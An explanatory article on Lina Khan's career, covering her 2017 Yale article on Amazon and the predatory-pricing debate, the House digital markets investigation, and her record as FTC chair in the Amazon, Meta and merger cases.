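# Lina Khan's career: from Amazon antitrust scholar to FTC chair

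## What did Khan's 2017 article on Amazon argue, and does the argument hold?

Lina Khan is an American legal scholar who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, from June 2021 to January 2025. US antitrust law prohibits monopolisation, collusion and mergers that harm competition. Khan became known for a student article, published in the Yale Law Journal in January 2017, which argued that judges and officials were missing Amazon's power because of how they applied antitrust law. Over the next four years she worked for an FTC commissioner, advised a House Judiciary Committee investigation of digital markets and joined the faculty of Columbia Law School. When she took office on 15 June 2021, Kovacic (2021), a former FTC chair, counted her among the leaders of a movement to transform American competition policy. The FTC sued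 Amazon in 2023, during her term. She now teaches at Columbia again and chairs the board of the New York City Economic Development Corporation, the nonprofit that carries out the city's development projects.

Before she had any legal training, Khan researched concentrated industries under Barry Lynn, who ran the Open Markets program at New America, a Washington think tank. She worked there from 2010 or 2011 (accounts differ) until 2014. In 2012 she and Lynn published a magazine article linking consolidation to the decline of new businesses. In 2014 she reported on retailers' plans to charge shoppers different prices for the same product, and wrote a paper with the law professor Zephyr Teachout on market structure and political power. All three themes reappear in the Amazon article, where she thanks Lynn for introducing her to the issues.

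### The law she set out to change

Khan opens *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* by explaining that until the 1970s, American judges and officials assessed competition largely by market structure. They worried about markets with only a few big firms, because such firms can match each other's prices without a formal agreement, keep newcomers out and squeeze suppliers and workers. They also worried about vertical integration, meaning one company operating at several stages of a trade. In Khan's example, a flour mill that owns a bakery can overcharge rival bakers for flour or refuse to sell to them. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 1962 when it stopped a large shoe manufacturer from merging with a large shoe retailer.

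Congress had also legislated repeatedly against predatory pricing, which is selling below cost to drive out or weaken rivals. In 1967 the Supreme Court ruled for Utah Pie, a frozen pie maker that had sued outside competitors for selling below cost in Salt Lake City. Utah Pie's share of that market had fallen from 66.5% to 45.3%. Khan concedes that the ruling seemed perverse, because it punished firms for taking market share from a near-monopolist.

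The ruling gave an opening to the Chicago School, the scholars who from the 1970s moved antitrust law from market structure to price theory. They argued that predatory pricing rarely makes sense, because the predator takes certain losses for gains that depend on its rival giving up and on prices then staying high long enough to recover those losses, even though high prices attract new competitors. They were equally unconcerned about vertical integration. In their view, a monopolist can already take all the available monopoly profit at its own stage of a trade, provided the products of the two stages are used in fixed proportions, so it would expand into the next stage only if that made it more efficient.

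The school's most influential book was Robert Bork's *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), whose title Khan adapted. Bork held that the only legitimate goal of antitrust law was consumer welfare, but he counted sellers as consumers. *Whatever Did Happen to the Antitrust Movement?* (Hovenkamp, 2018) gives the example of a practice that earns sellers $100 and costs buyers $60, which Bork would have counted as a net improvement. Judges and agencies mostly took the phrase more literally. The consumer welfare standard, as they apply it, tests business conduct by its effect on consumers, which they measure mostly by price and output.

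In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court turned the Chicago view of predatory pricing into a two-part test. A plaintiff must show that the defendant priced below cost and that recoupment is likely, meaning that the defendant can later hold prices far enough above the competitive level to earn back its losses, including the time value of the money. Few plaintiffs have succeeded since. Khan found only one recent case, from 2005, in which plaintiffs had even survived a motion for summary judgment.

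### Why losing money could pay

Khan starts with Amazon's finances. The company took in $107 billion in 2015, yet its highest yearly net income was below 1% of sales, and it had reported losses in two of the previous five years. Its shares nevertheless traded at more than 900 times earnings. Jeff Bezos, the founder, had told shareholders early on that he would put growth first, and they kept buying the stock.

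Khan argues that investors accept heavy early losses because online platforms tend towards winner-take-all markets. Each customer review makes Amazon's site more useful to the next customer, and each search gives the company data it can use to tailor what it offers, so an early lead tends to grow. If she is right, it is rational to lose money at the start to win the market, and the Chicago School was wrong to assume that firms always put profit ahead of growth.

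Amazon's membership scheme, Prime, is one of her better examples. A member paid $79 a year and, by a 2011 estimate, cost Amazon at least $90 in shipping and video. But customers bought about 150% more from Amazon after they joined, and one study found that fewer than 1% of members were likely to consider a competing site in the same shopping session.

Amazon could then recover its losses in ways that judges seldom examine. It sold bestselling e-books at $9.99, for a time below what it paid publishers, and through 2009 it made around 90% of all e-book sales. Khan suggests that it could recover the money on obscure titles or printed books. It could also get the money from publishers, and when it renewed its contract with Hachette, it asked for payment for services as basic as the pre-order button. Because its investors were patient, it could wait years to do any of this. By one count, Amazon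 changed prices more than 2.5 million times a day, so a court might struggle to establish that prices had risen.

Khan's other complaint is that Amazon's vertical integration does harm, first to the businesses that depend on the company. In delivery, Amazon used its volume to win discounts that some estimates put at 70%. Khan argues that carriers made up the difference by charging independent sellers more, which pushed those sellers towards Amazon's own storage and shipping service. On Amazon Marketplace, where outside merchants sell through Amazon's site, the company can watch what sells and then sell it too. One merchant's sales of stuffed-animal pillows fell from up to 100 a day to 20 after Amazon began offering the same pillows at the same price, with better placement.

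### The Diapers.com price war

Khan comes closest to a complete account of predation in the case of Quidsi, the company behind Diapers.com. Quidsi had grown from nothing to $300 million in annual sales within a few years. In 2009 Amazon approached its founders about buying the company, and they declined. Soon afterwards Amazon cut its prices for diapers and other baby products by up to 30%. When Quidsi's executives experimented with lowering their own prices, they saw Amazon's software lower Amazon's prices in response.

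In September 2010 Amazon launched Amazon Mom, which offered a year of free two-day shipping and a further 30% off diapers for customers who took monthly deliveries. Quidsi's executives calculated that Amazon was on course to lose $100 million in three months on diapers alone. Quidsi's growth slowed, its investors grew wary, and it opened talks with Walmart. Amazon offered $540 million and gave Quidsi 48 hours to respond. Walmart's final bid was higher, but the founders chose Amazon "largely out of fear," according to the journalist Brad Stone, whose reporting Khan relies on.

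Amazon then scaled back Amazon Mom. In November 2011 it temporarily closed the program to new members. By February 2012 it had cut the 30% discounts to 20% and the free year of shipping to three months. Khan writes that Amazon made more cuts in November 2014, when the discount on baby wipes fell from 20% to 5%.

If Quidsi had sued under *Brooke Group*, it would first have had to prove that Amazon priced below cost. The $100 million loss is an estimate by Quidsi's executives, so a judge would have needed to see Amazon's books. Most appeals courts compare the price with average variable cost, which is roughly what each extra unit costs to supply. Still, this part of the test is meant to catch losses on that scale.

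Recoupment is much harder to prove. A box of diapers with a list price of $50 costs $35 at 30% off and $40 at 20% off. Khan shows that the price went up, but a plaintiff would also have to show that $40 was more than a competitive market would charge, and she doesn't establish that. The $40 may only cover the cost of selling the box. Even if the whole $5 increase were monopoly profit, Amazon would have had to sell diapers with a list value of $1 billion to recover $100 million, before interest. That $1 billion is more than three times Quidsi's annual sales of all its products.

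Amazon could also gain in ways the test doesn't count. A parent who joined for the diapers might go on to buy books and televisions, and a weakened rival might sell itself for less. Khan puts most weight on intimidation, arguing that any start-up that saw what happened to Quidsi would hesitate to enter the same business, and its investors would hesitate even more. She also makes a strong point against Bork, who had written that merger law would make it hard for a predator to end a price war by buying its victim. The FTC examined Amazon's purchase of Quidsi for four and a half months and let it through.

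Her figures support only a more limited claim, though. In 2016 Amazon had 43% of the online market for baby supplies, Walmart 23% and Target 18%. Amazon's lead was strong but well short of a monopoly, and Walmart's and Target's shares are hard to reconcile with her statement that no real rival had emerged.

### Two ways to govern a platform

Khan argues that lawmakers should tighten antitrust law if they want competition among platforms. If they think such markets will always produce one or two giants, they should instead accept the giants and regulate them.

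On the first path, courts would drop the recoupment requirement for dominant platforms and presume predation whenever they sold below cost. She suggests treating a platform as dominant once it holds more than about 40% of a line of business, measured locally. A ride-hailing company with 35% of the national market but 75% of Nashville's would count as dominant there. A platform could still defend itself by showing a business justification, such as launching a new product, building demand to an efficient scale or matching a competitor.

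To address vertical integration, Khan proposes that the agencies review mergers that transfer important data, even when the purchase price is small. Her stricter proposal would bar a dominant platform from competing with the businesses that depend on it, so Amazon would have to separate its own retail business from its marketplace. She modeled this rule on banking, where Congress has long kept banks out of most other commerce. Lawyers call such a rule structural separation, and she later wrote an article about it, "The Separation of Platforms and Commerce".

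The second path would make Amazon something like a common carrier, a business that must by law serve everyone on fair and equal terms, as railways were. Amazon could stay whole and keep the benefits of its size, but it could not favour its own goods or discriminate among sellers. Khan was less keen on having officials set Amazon's prices, because a fair return would be hard to determine for a company that invests in so many things. She also considered a milder rule that would make the owner of a facility share it if competitors need it and cannot duplicate it, but she noted that the Supreme Court had disparaged that doctrine in 2004. She thought stronger antitrust law was more feasible in the short run.

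### The objections

The article quickly became the best-known text of the New Brandeis movement, the scholars and officials who want antitrust law to limit private power as well as high prices. The movement is named after Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who saw moral value in networks of small independent businesses. Opponents call it "hipster antitrust". Medvedovsky (2018) wrote that the movement "arguably reached maturity" with Khan's article, and by September 2018 the New York Times had credited her with a breakthrough idea. Some advocates of tougher enforcement did not follow her, and Melamed (2020), in *Antitrust Law and Its Critics*, distinguishes the New Brandeis writers from progressives who would work within the existing framework.

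Herbert Hovenkamp of the University of Pennsylvania disputed the central argument. Citing Khan's article, he complained that the movement never explains how a retailer such as Amazon could recover its losses by raising prices later, and that it confuses predation with investment.

Taken literally, the first charge is wrong, because Khan spends several pages on ways to recover the losses. She even quotes a treatise Hovenkamp co-wrote, which says that a predator might cut the price of one product and recoup on several, and that the courts "have not dealt adequately with this problem". The plaintiff's case in *Brooke Group* rested on a similar theory, that the defendant would lose money on generic cigarettes and earn it back on branded ones. The case also weakens Khan's argument a little, because it suggests that the test can count recoupment on a second product if the plaintiff has the evidence.

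Khan's argument lacks evidence. She shows that Amazon had ways to recoup its losses but never estimates how much it recouped by any of them. She says outright that there is no public evidence that Amazon charges personalised prices. She also argues, fairly, that such evidence would be very hard to get, but without it a judge has little basis for a ruling.

Hovenkamp's second charge is stronger. A company can lose money because it sells diapers below cost or because it is building warehouses, and Amazon had spent $13.9 billion on warehouses since 2010. Khan does not always separate the two kinds of loss. Amazon had also begun to report steady profits by the time she published. She concedes this in her eighth footnote, but replies that she is interested in the losses Amazon once took to win certain markets, the investors who backed it anyway, and whether that history undermines the assumption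 that losing money is rational only if the company later recoups its losses.

She treats the share price as further evidence, arguing that investors would not pay so much unless they expected Amazon to recoup its losses. The economist David Henderson, a critic of antitrust law, wrote on Econlib in 2018 that this was a good point, but it seems weaker than he allowed. A share price reflects how much investors expect a company to earn and is little evidence of where the money will come from. Khan reports in her own notes that in early 2016 Amazon's cloud computing business produced 67% of operating income from less than a tenth of revenue, so investors may have been paying for that business. She comes closest to answering the investment problem with the business justification defence, but a lawyer for Amazon could argue fairly easily that it covers the launch of the Kindle e-reader.

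Henderson also objected to Khan's account of history. Khan presents Standard Oil as a proven predator and never mentions John McGee's 1958 study, which concluded that it was not one. She cites a 2012 article by Christopher Leslie that revisits the revisionist account, but she does not mention the dispute in her main text.

The most detailed challenge to Khan's facts came in 2023 from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. ITIF's *The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform* points out that Amazon's $9.99 e-book price roughly matched what publishers charged it when the Kindle launched in 2007. Amazon began selling below cost in 2009, when publishers withdrew a 20% wholesale discount and it didn't raise its price. Khan reports the same sequence in a footnote, but her main text says that Amazon entered the market by pricing bestsellers below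 cost. The dates matter because Amazon must have built much of its 90% share before the clear losses began. Khan could reply that Amazon still had around 65% of the market years later, after Sony had closed its US e-book store and Barnes & Noble had sharply cut its spending on the Nook. That is evidence of lasting dominance, but it doesn't show that the losses caused it.

ITIF argues that Khan defined the market too narrowly in discussing Quidsi, since parents also buy diapers in supermarkets. It adds that both Diapers.com and the big store chains had entered online retail. Khan's reply, in effect, is that very few companies can afford to attract customers to a website, even though anyone can open one. Jet.com, the one start-up she names that set out to challenge Amazon, soon sold itself to Walmart. But she does not address the supermarkets, and if they belong in the market, Amazon seems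 unlikely to recoup any of its losses on diapers.

ITIF argues more broadly that platforms often charge one group of users less than cost to attract another, as when a ride-hailing app charges passengers nothing for access and takes its fee from drivers. Khan noted that economists tend to draw lenient conclusions from the literature on such pricing, but she gave no method for distinguishing this kind of subsidy from predatory pricing.

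Joshua Wright, a former FTC commissioner, and three co-authors defend the consumer welfare standard itself in *Requiem for a Paradox* (Wright, Dorsey et al., 2019). They argue that antitrust law became coherent and workable over the past half-century, after doing more harm than good for much of its earlier history. They fear that the new movement would use the law to pursue other goals, such as reducing inequality and protecting small firms.

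Khan bases part of her answer on legislative history. Senator John Sherman, for whom the 1890 antitrust act is named, compared an "autocrat of trade" to a king, and prices were stable or falling at the time, so high prices cannot have been the only complaint. She also argues that the standard fails even to protect consumers. Buyers care about quality, variety and innovation as well as price, and officials who wait for prices to rise will act after the competition has gone. In a 2018 essay, "The Ideological Roots of America's Market Power Problem", she blamed the consumer welfare philosophy itself, not just timid enforcement. In another essay that year, "The New Brandeis Movement", she denied that bigness is bad in itself, since some industries tend naturally towards monopoly and need regulation instead.

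This answers the objection about purpose better than the one about workability. Hovenkamp notes that a judge who counts only the welfare of buyers has nothing to trade off. Khan wants judges to consider entry barriers, conflicts of interest, gatekeepers, control of data and bargaining power, but she does not say how much weight each should get. Her rule on predatory pricing is easier to apply, because a court can at least try to measure whether a firm has a 40% share and prices below cost. But in 2010 that rule might have forced Amazon to charge parents more for diapers, and Khan does not estimate what they would have gained later if Quidsi had stayed independent.

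## How did she get from law school to the head of the FTC in four years?

Khan graduated from Yale in 2017 and went back to work for Barry Lynn, this time as legal director of his Open Markets group. The group was still part of New America, which took money from Google. That June the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Lynn published a statement on New America's website that praised the fine and urged American officials to do the same. By the end of August New America had cut ties with him, and he and his staff formed the independent Open Markets Institute.

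Lynn blamed Google for his dismissal. The New York Times reported that Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Schmidt's family foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999. Lynn said that Schmidt had complained about the statement to New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter. Slaughter denied that Google had influenced her, and said she had dismissed Lynn because he would not follow the organisation's standards of openness and collegiality. Google also denied any role and said it respected the independence of the groups it funds.

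Nobody has produced a message in which Google asked for the split. But the Times also quoted an email from the year before, in which Slaughter warned Lynn about a conference critical of Google and said he was putting other people's funding at risk, so Google may not have needed to ask. Khan had long written about economic power turning into political power, and she now had an example from her own office. Three years later, the House investigators she worked with listed funding think tanks among the ways large platforms shape their own regulation.

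### Rules instead of lawsuits

Khan had planned to clerk for Stephen Reinhardt, a federal appeals judge, but he died in March 2018. That year she became a legal fellow to Rohit Chopra, a newly appointed Democratic commissioner at the FTC, and took up a research fellowship at Columbia Law School.

She and Chopra wrote "The Case for 'Unfair Methods of Competition' Rulemaking", which the University of Chicago Law Review published in 2020. The act that created the FTC in 1914 prohibits "unfair methods of competition" without defining them. The agency had nearly always worked out the meaning one lawsuit at a time, mostly under the rule of reason, in which a judge weighs the harm a practice does to competition against its benefits. Chopra and Khan objected that this leaves businesses unsure what the law forbids, makes cases slow and expensive, and gives the public no say. They wanted the FTC to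 propose rules declaring particular practices unfair, take comments from anyone affected, and then apply the final rules to everyone.

Chopra and Khan found the power to do this in a clause of the 1914 act that lets the agency "make rules and regulations" to carry out the statute. A federal appeals court had accepted that reading in 1973, when it upheld a rule requiring octane ratings on petrol pumps. Two years later Congress added new procedures for the FTC's consumer protection rules but not for its competition rules, which they took as a sign that the power survived.

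The argument was respectable, but the agency had barely used the power, and no later court had tested it against a major competition rule. Khan relied on the argument as chair when the FTC banned most noncompete clauses. Most of the proposals in her Amazon article depended on judges or Congress changing the law, whereas a rule needed only the votes of three of the FTC's five commissioners.

### Separating platforms from commerce

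Khan's Amazon article discussed structural separation only briefly. Khan (2019) traced its history and defended it more fully in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*. Strict separation bars a platform's owner from also owning a business that competes with the platform's customers. A looser form lets one company own both if it runs them as separate affiliates. Khan doubted that anything short of strict separation would work for the big platforms.

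Her oldest American precedent comes from the coal railways. By 1900 six railway companies owned 90% of the country's anthracite, and they refused to give independent mines enough wagons to get their coal to market. Congress had outlawed discrimination by railways in 1887. In 1906 it also barred them from carrying goods they had produced or owned, although timber companies won an exemption. In banking, a 1956 law stopped companies that controlled two or more banks from buying most other kinds of business, partly to prevent biased lending. A bank that owned a shop might refuse credit to a competing shop.

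The precedents also show that companies will work hard to escape a separation. The Supreme Court at first let railways carry coal from companies in which they only held shares, and closing that gap took several more cases. The six largest banks got around the 1956 law by forming holding companies with only one bank each, until Congress extended the law to such companies in 1970.

Khan still preferred separation to policing conduct, because a company barred from favouring its own products still has a reason to do it, and officials have to catch it. She pointed to Google's purchase of ITA, whose flight search software rival travel sites used. The Justice Department allowed the deal in 2011 on condition that Google wall off the rivals' data, and the public has never learned whether Google complied. Amazon's data worried her more. The company can see which products a shopper clicked on but did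 not buy, and the exact price change that led to a sale. One study of women's clothing found that Amazon had begun selling a quarter of the top items that outside merchants sold first.

The main objection to separation is that it loses the savings from integration. When two companies in a chain both have market power, each adds its own markup. In a textbook case with no costs, where demand falls steadily to zero at $100, an integrated monopolist charges $50, but two separate monopolists bring the final price to $75. The effect should be much smaller on Amazon's marketplace, where many merchants compete and have little room for their own markup. Khan conceded that prices might rise anyway and that platforms might invest less in neighbouring products, but she thought innovation by outsiders was probably worth more.

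Her evidence for this was mixed. Early research found that when Amazon started selling a merchant's product, prices and customer satisfaction did not change, but merchants became less likely to keep offering it. Critics can argue that shoppers lost nothing, though Khan can reply that a ban would hurt them little because they gained nothing either. She feared that merchants would never develop some products, a harm nobody had measured. She also left open how to separate a platform from its products, for example how to decide which apps a phone's operating system needs, and suggested reviewing any separation every two or three years.

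### The House investigation

The House Judiciary Committee announced a bipartisan investigation of digital markets on 3 June 2019. Its antitrust subcommittee, led by the Rhode Island Democrat David Cicilline, conducted most of it, and Khan joined the majority staff as counsel. Her earlier arguments about Amazon had relied on news reports and public filings, but as counsel she could help request the company's emails.

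In September the committee sent detailed requests to Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google's parent company, and it later counted 1,287,997 documents in its record. Google supplied 1,135,398, or 88%, while Amazon supplied 24,299 and Apple 2,246. The staff said they did not take Google's volume as a sign of quality. All four companies missed the first deadline. They also withheld material that they considered privileged or that concerned current antitrust investigations, and the committee decided it did not have time to force them to produce it.

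The staff also interviewed more than 240 people, including competitors and former employees. Some businesses declined to help because they feared retaliation. Others spoke anonymously. The final report cites many of them only by a source number, so outsiders cannot check what they said.

On 29 July 2020 Jeff Bezos, Tim Cook, Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai testified by video for nearly six hours. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked Bezos whether Amazon used merchants' data to develop its own products. He replied that company policy forbade it, but that he could not guarantee nobody had broken the policy. Cook said that Apple treated every app developer the same. Phillip Shoemaker, who once ran Apple's app reviews, later told the staff that this was not honest. Jim Jordan, the senior Republican on the full committee, used much of his time to accuse the companies of bias against conservatives.

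The Democratic staff released the House Judiciary Committee's *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (2020) on 6 October. They concluded that Facebook had a monopoly in social networking and Google in general search and search advertising. They also found that Apple had monopoly power over the distribution of apps on its devices, and Amazon over many of the small businesses that sell through its site. Amazon called these sellers "partners" in public and "internal competitors" in its own documents. The staff thought Amazon's share of US online retail was probably 50% or more, not the usual estimate of about 40%. Both figures leave out physical shops, an omission that critics of the Amazon article had already complained about.

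The staff's findings strengthened Khan's best example from 2017, the diaper price war. She had only an estimate of Amazon's losses by Quidsi's executives. The staff obtained documents showing that Amazon had been willing to lose $200 million in a single quarter to put pressure on Diapers.com, which it regarded as its most significant rival in the category. The documents are much better evidence of what Amazon intended, but they do less to establish recoupment, because a bigger loss is harder to earn back and the staff did not show that Amazon ever did.

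They also criticized the agency that Khan would soon run. Zuckerberg had written in 2012 that Facebook "can likely always just buy any competitive startups". Of Facebook's nearly 100 acquisitions, the FTC had extensively investigated only one, the 2012 purchase of Instagram, which it allowed. The four companies had bought more than 500 businesses since 1998, and the antitrust agencies had blocked none of those purchases.

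Cicilline had asked the staff for a list of possible reforms, and many of those they proposed had already appeared in Khan's writing. They recommended that Congress consider structural separation, a duty on dominant platforms to offer equal terms for equal service, and a presumption against any further acquisitions by those platforms. They also wanted to override *Brooke Group* so that plaintiffs would no longer have to prove recoupment. That went beyond her 2017 proposal, which would have dropped the requirement only for dominant platforms. The staff also proposed civil penalties for violations of the FTC's competition rules.

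The official edition of the report lists Khan as one of several lawyers under Slade Bond, the subcommittee's chief counsel, although some profiles say she led the investigation. The Los Angeles Review of Books, which interviewed her about her contribution, also described her as counsel. The report does not record who drafted what, but the overlap with her earlier work suggests she had a lot of influence on the recommendations. Other people held the same views, however. On structural separation, the staff cited submissions from outside experts, including Zephyr Teachout, her co-author from 2014, and Sally Hubbard of the Open Markets Institute.

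### What Congress did with the report

No Republican signed the report, but Republicans disagreed with it to different degrees. Ken Buck of Colorado accepted much of the evidence and supported more money for the agencies, tougher merger review and rules to help users move their data, but he rejected structural separation. Jordan dismissed the recommendations as radical and complained that Democrats had ignored censorship of conservatives.

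Outside Congress, ITIF's *Seventeen Flaws in the Cicilline Antitrust Report on Competition in Digital Markets* (2020) accused the staff of favouring small firms and of mistaking long-term investment for predation. The second charge is also the best objection to the Amazon article. The Diapers.com documents rebut it only for one price war, where they tie Amazon's losses to a particular rival, and not for Amazon's losses in general. The report's diagnosis was less unusual than its remedies. ProMarket (2020), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, compared the report with 21 earlier ones by competition authorities and expert panels, which had largely agreed that governments should do more to promote digital competition but disagreed about how.

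The full committee adopted the report in April 2021. On 11 June members of both parties introduced five bills based on it, and the committee approved all five later that month. Four of them would have changed how the platforms do business:

- The American Choice and Innovation Online Act would have stopped large platforms from favouring their own products.
- The Platform Competition and Opportunity Act would have restricted their acquisitions.
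- The ACCESS Act would have made them let users take their data to competing services.
- The Ending Platform Monopolies Act, the closest to Khan's 2019 article, would have allowed enforcers to break up platforms with conflicts of interest. It got through the committee by 21 votes to 20.

None of these four reached a vote on the House floor. A Senate version of the first bill cleared committee 16 to 6 in January 2022 but also stalled. The fifth bill, which raised the fees companies pay to notify the government of very large mergers, became law in December 2022 as part of a spending act. So did a related bill that helps state attorneys general keep their antitrust cases in the courts they choose. Congress had made enforcement a little easier, but it had not changed the recoupment test or required platforms to separate their businesses.

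### Nomination and confirmation

Khan joined Columbia's faculty as an associate professor in July 2020. On 22 March 2021 President Biden announced that he would nominate her to the FTC. Mike Lee of Utah, the senior Republican on the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, had objected earlier, when news of the choice leaked. He said that someone less than four years out of law school lacked the experience to be a commissioner, and that her views were far from a prudent approach to the law.

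Lee had a point about Khan's experience. She had studied the FTC, advised one of its commissioners and helped investigate the companies it was supposed to police, but she had never managed a large organisation or built a career trying cases. That inexperience matters more for the chair, who runs the agency and directs its staff, than for the other four commissioners, who mostly vote and write opinions.

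The Senate confirmed her as a commissioner on 15 June 2021 by 69 votes to 28. Democrats and their allies held 50 seats, so at least 19 Republicans must have voted for her. Biden made her chair later that day, which did not require another Senate vote.

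## What did she do as FTC chair, and how much of it lasted?

The president appoints the FTC's five commissioners with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may come from one party. Under the statute in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the chair supervises the staff, divides up their work and controls spending, but needs the other commissioners' approval to appoint the heads of the main bureaus. Lawsuits, settlements and rules need a majority vote. Khan lost her majority in October 2021, when Rohit Chopra left to run another agency, and regained it when Alvaro Bedoya joined in May 2022. In between, she could do little that both Republicans opposed.

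Courts limit the agency further. The FTC can bring a case before its own administrative judge, and the commissioners hear any appeal (FTC, 2025). But a company that loses before the commissioners can go to a federal appeals court. To stop a merger before it closes, the FTC normally has to ask a federal judge for an injunction.

Khan set out her aims in a memo to staff, "Vision and Priorities for the FTC", on 22 September 2021. She wanted tougher action on mergers, on "dominant intermediaries" that can raise fees and dictate terms, and on contract terms such as noncompete clauses and limits on repair. She also wanted staff to consider harm to workers and independent businesses as well as to consumers. Four lawyers at the firm Skadden predicted that judges would keep applying the consumer welfare standard and that, unless Congress changed the law, there would be a gap between what Khan wanted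 and what she could win (Reinhart, Sunshine and colleagues, 2021, *FTC Chair Khan Highlights Key Policy Priorities Going Forward*).

### The monopoly cases

The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon on 26 September 2023. The FTC's *Complaint* accuses Amazon of illegally maintaining two monopolies, one as an "online superstore" for shoppers and one as a seller of services to merchants on its marketplace.

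The main accusation is that Amazon punishes merchants for charging less elsewhere. Suppose a merchant sells a lamp for $50 on Amazon and $45 on a site with lower fees. If Amazon's software finds the cheaper offer, Amazon can remove the merchant from the Buy Box, the panel through which most shoppers buy. The easiest way back is to raise the other price to $50, and the rival site then gains nothing by charging lower fees. The FTC and the states say these rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year (Rhodes 2026, *Price Fixing*). Amazon says the rules protect customers' trust.

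The FTC also alleges that Amazon in effect forces merchants to use its warehouses and delivery if they want their goods to qualify for Prime. That raises their costs and makes it harder to sell on other sites. The agency's third allegation is that Amazon used an algorithm called Project Nessie to raise prices when it expected other shops to follow.

The law professor Richard Pierce argued in *FTC v. Amazon Should Be Khan v. Khan* that this case contradicted the article that made Khan famous, because she had attacked Amazon for charging too little and was now suing it for making things too expensive. He is right that the emphasis changed. The FTC makes no predatory pricing claim, so it does not have to prove recoupment. ITIF's *FTC vs. Amazon* (2023) also noted that many of the article's theories were missing from the case.

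The two accounts can both be true. Khan's article had already argued that Amazon could recover early losses from the businesses that depend on it, and Amazon's fees to merchants are central to the lawsuit. The lawsuit's claim about warehouses comes almost directly from her article. Truth on the Market's *The FTC's Gambit Against Amazon* (2023) noted the resemblance before the FTC sued. The FTC made its larger concession in the kind of harm it alleged. Khan had criticized the consumer welfare standard, but her agency brought a case that a judge could accept under it, which was probably the only sensible choice.

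Judge John Chun in Seattle let most of the FTC's case against Amazon go ahead in 2024 and is due to begin a trial without a jury on 29 March 2027. Amazon asked him in October 2026 to throw out part of the case, and the last replies are due on 23 December. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the two sides have also argued over whether to start the trial later, because a California judge's delay to another Amazon trial could disrupt the schedule. If the FTC wins, it may ask for a breakup, according to the law firm Cahill (2023). So far the suit has done little for merchants. Sellers in Knox's *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (2026) say that Amazon's fees and policies have become worse since the FTC sued.

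The agency got a much faster result over Prime subscriptions. It sued in June 2023, alleging that Amazon had enrolled people without their clear consent and deliberately made it hard to cancel. In September 2025 Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking customers' billing details before telling them the terms. Days later, just after the trial began, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. This is probably the most tangible result of Khan's term, but the FTC won it under consumer protection law, without a new theory of monopoly.

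Under Khan's successors, the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon again on 31 August 2026, alleging that it overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion, as Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions* reports. Amazon (2026) replied that its average price per click, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 through 2024.

The FTC sued Meta, then called Facebook, in December 2020, under a Republican chair and before Khan arrived. It alleged that the company had protected a monopoly in personal social networking by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the complaint in June 2021 because the agency had offered almost nothing to support its estimate of Facebook's market share. Khan's FTC filed a more detailed complaint that August, and Boasberg let it proceed in January 2022.

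Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025, after a trial that spring. The law allows the FTC to seek an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" it, so he required proof that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the trial. He found that it did not, because TikTok and YouTube now compete with it. The FTC has appealed, and MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that it pressed the appeals court in October 2026 to reinstate the case. Meta responds that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). Those figures help explain why Boasberg counted TikTok as a rival, but they don't show that people have anywhere else to keep up with their friends, which is the market the FTC says Meta monopolised.

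### The demands that she step aside

Within weeks of Khan's appointment, Amazon and Facebook each asked that she recuse herself from FTC decisions about them. They argued that her articles and her work on the House report showed she had already made up her mind. Khan refused and took part in the monopoly cases against both companies.

Boasberg rejected Facebook's argument in January 2022. He reasoned that Khan had acted as a prosecutor when she voted to sue, and that prosecutors don't have to be as neutral as judges. It would be odd if an official could not enforce a law because she had studied the companies it applies to.

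Meta had a better argument for Khan's recusal when the FTC challenged its purchase of Within, which made a virtual reality fitness app. The agency also opened a case before its own administrative judge, so Khan might have had to hear an appeal. Lorielle Pankey, the FTC's ethics official, did not think Khan had broken any ethics rule but advised her to step aside to avoid the appearance of bias. Khan and the commission rejected the advice. It later emerged that Pankey owned Meta stock, although Khan and her colleagues issued a unanimous statement supporting Pankey. The FTC dropped the case before any appeal reached the commissioners.

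### Mergers in court and out of it

These were the main merger challenges of her term. The FTC had started the Illumina case about two and a half months before she took over.

| Deal | FTC challenge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Illumina–Grail (cancer tests) | March 2021 | Commission ordered a sale in April 2023. Appeals court set the order aside in December 2023 but backed much of the FTC's reasoning. Illumina spun Grail off in June 2024. |
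| Nvidia–Arm (chips) | December 2021 | Companies dropped the deal in February 2022. |
| Lockheed Martin–Aerojet (rocket engines) | January 2022 | Lockheed dropped the deal in February 2022. |
| Meta–Within (virtual reality) | July 2022 | Judge refused an injunction in January 2023. Deal closed in February. |
| Microsoft–Activision Blizzard (video games) | December 2022 | Judge refused an injunction in July 2023. Deal closed in October. FTC lost its appeal and dropped the case in May 2025. |
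| IQVIA–Propel Media (advertising to doctors) | July 2023 | Judge granted an injunction in December 2023. Companies dropped the deal in January 2024. |
| Sanofi–Maze (drug licence) | December 2023 | Sanofi dropped the deal the same month. |
| Kroger–Albertsons (supermarkets) | February 2024 | Judge granted an injunction in December 2024. Albertsons ended the deal the next day. |
| Tapestry–Capri (handbags) | April 2024 | Judge granted an injunction in October 2024. Companies dropped the deal in November. |
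| Tempur Sealy–Mattress Firm (mattresses) | July 2024 | Judge refused an injunction in January 2025. Deal closed in February. |

House Republicans accused Khan of bringing weak cases to push Congress into changing the law. She denied at a 2023 hearing that she had brought any case expecting to lose, but she accepted that her approach carried risks.

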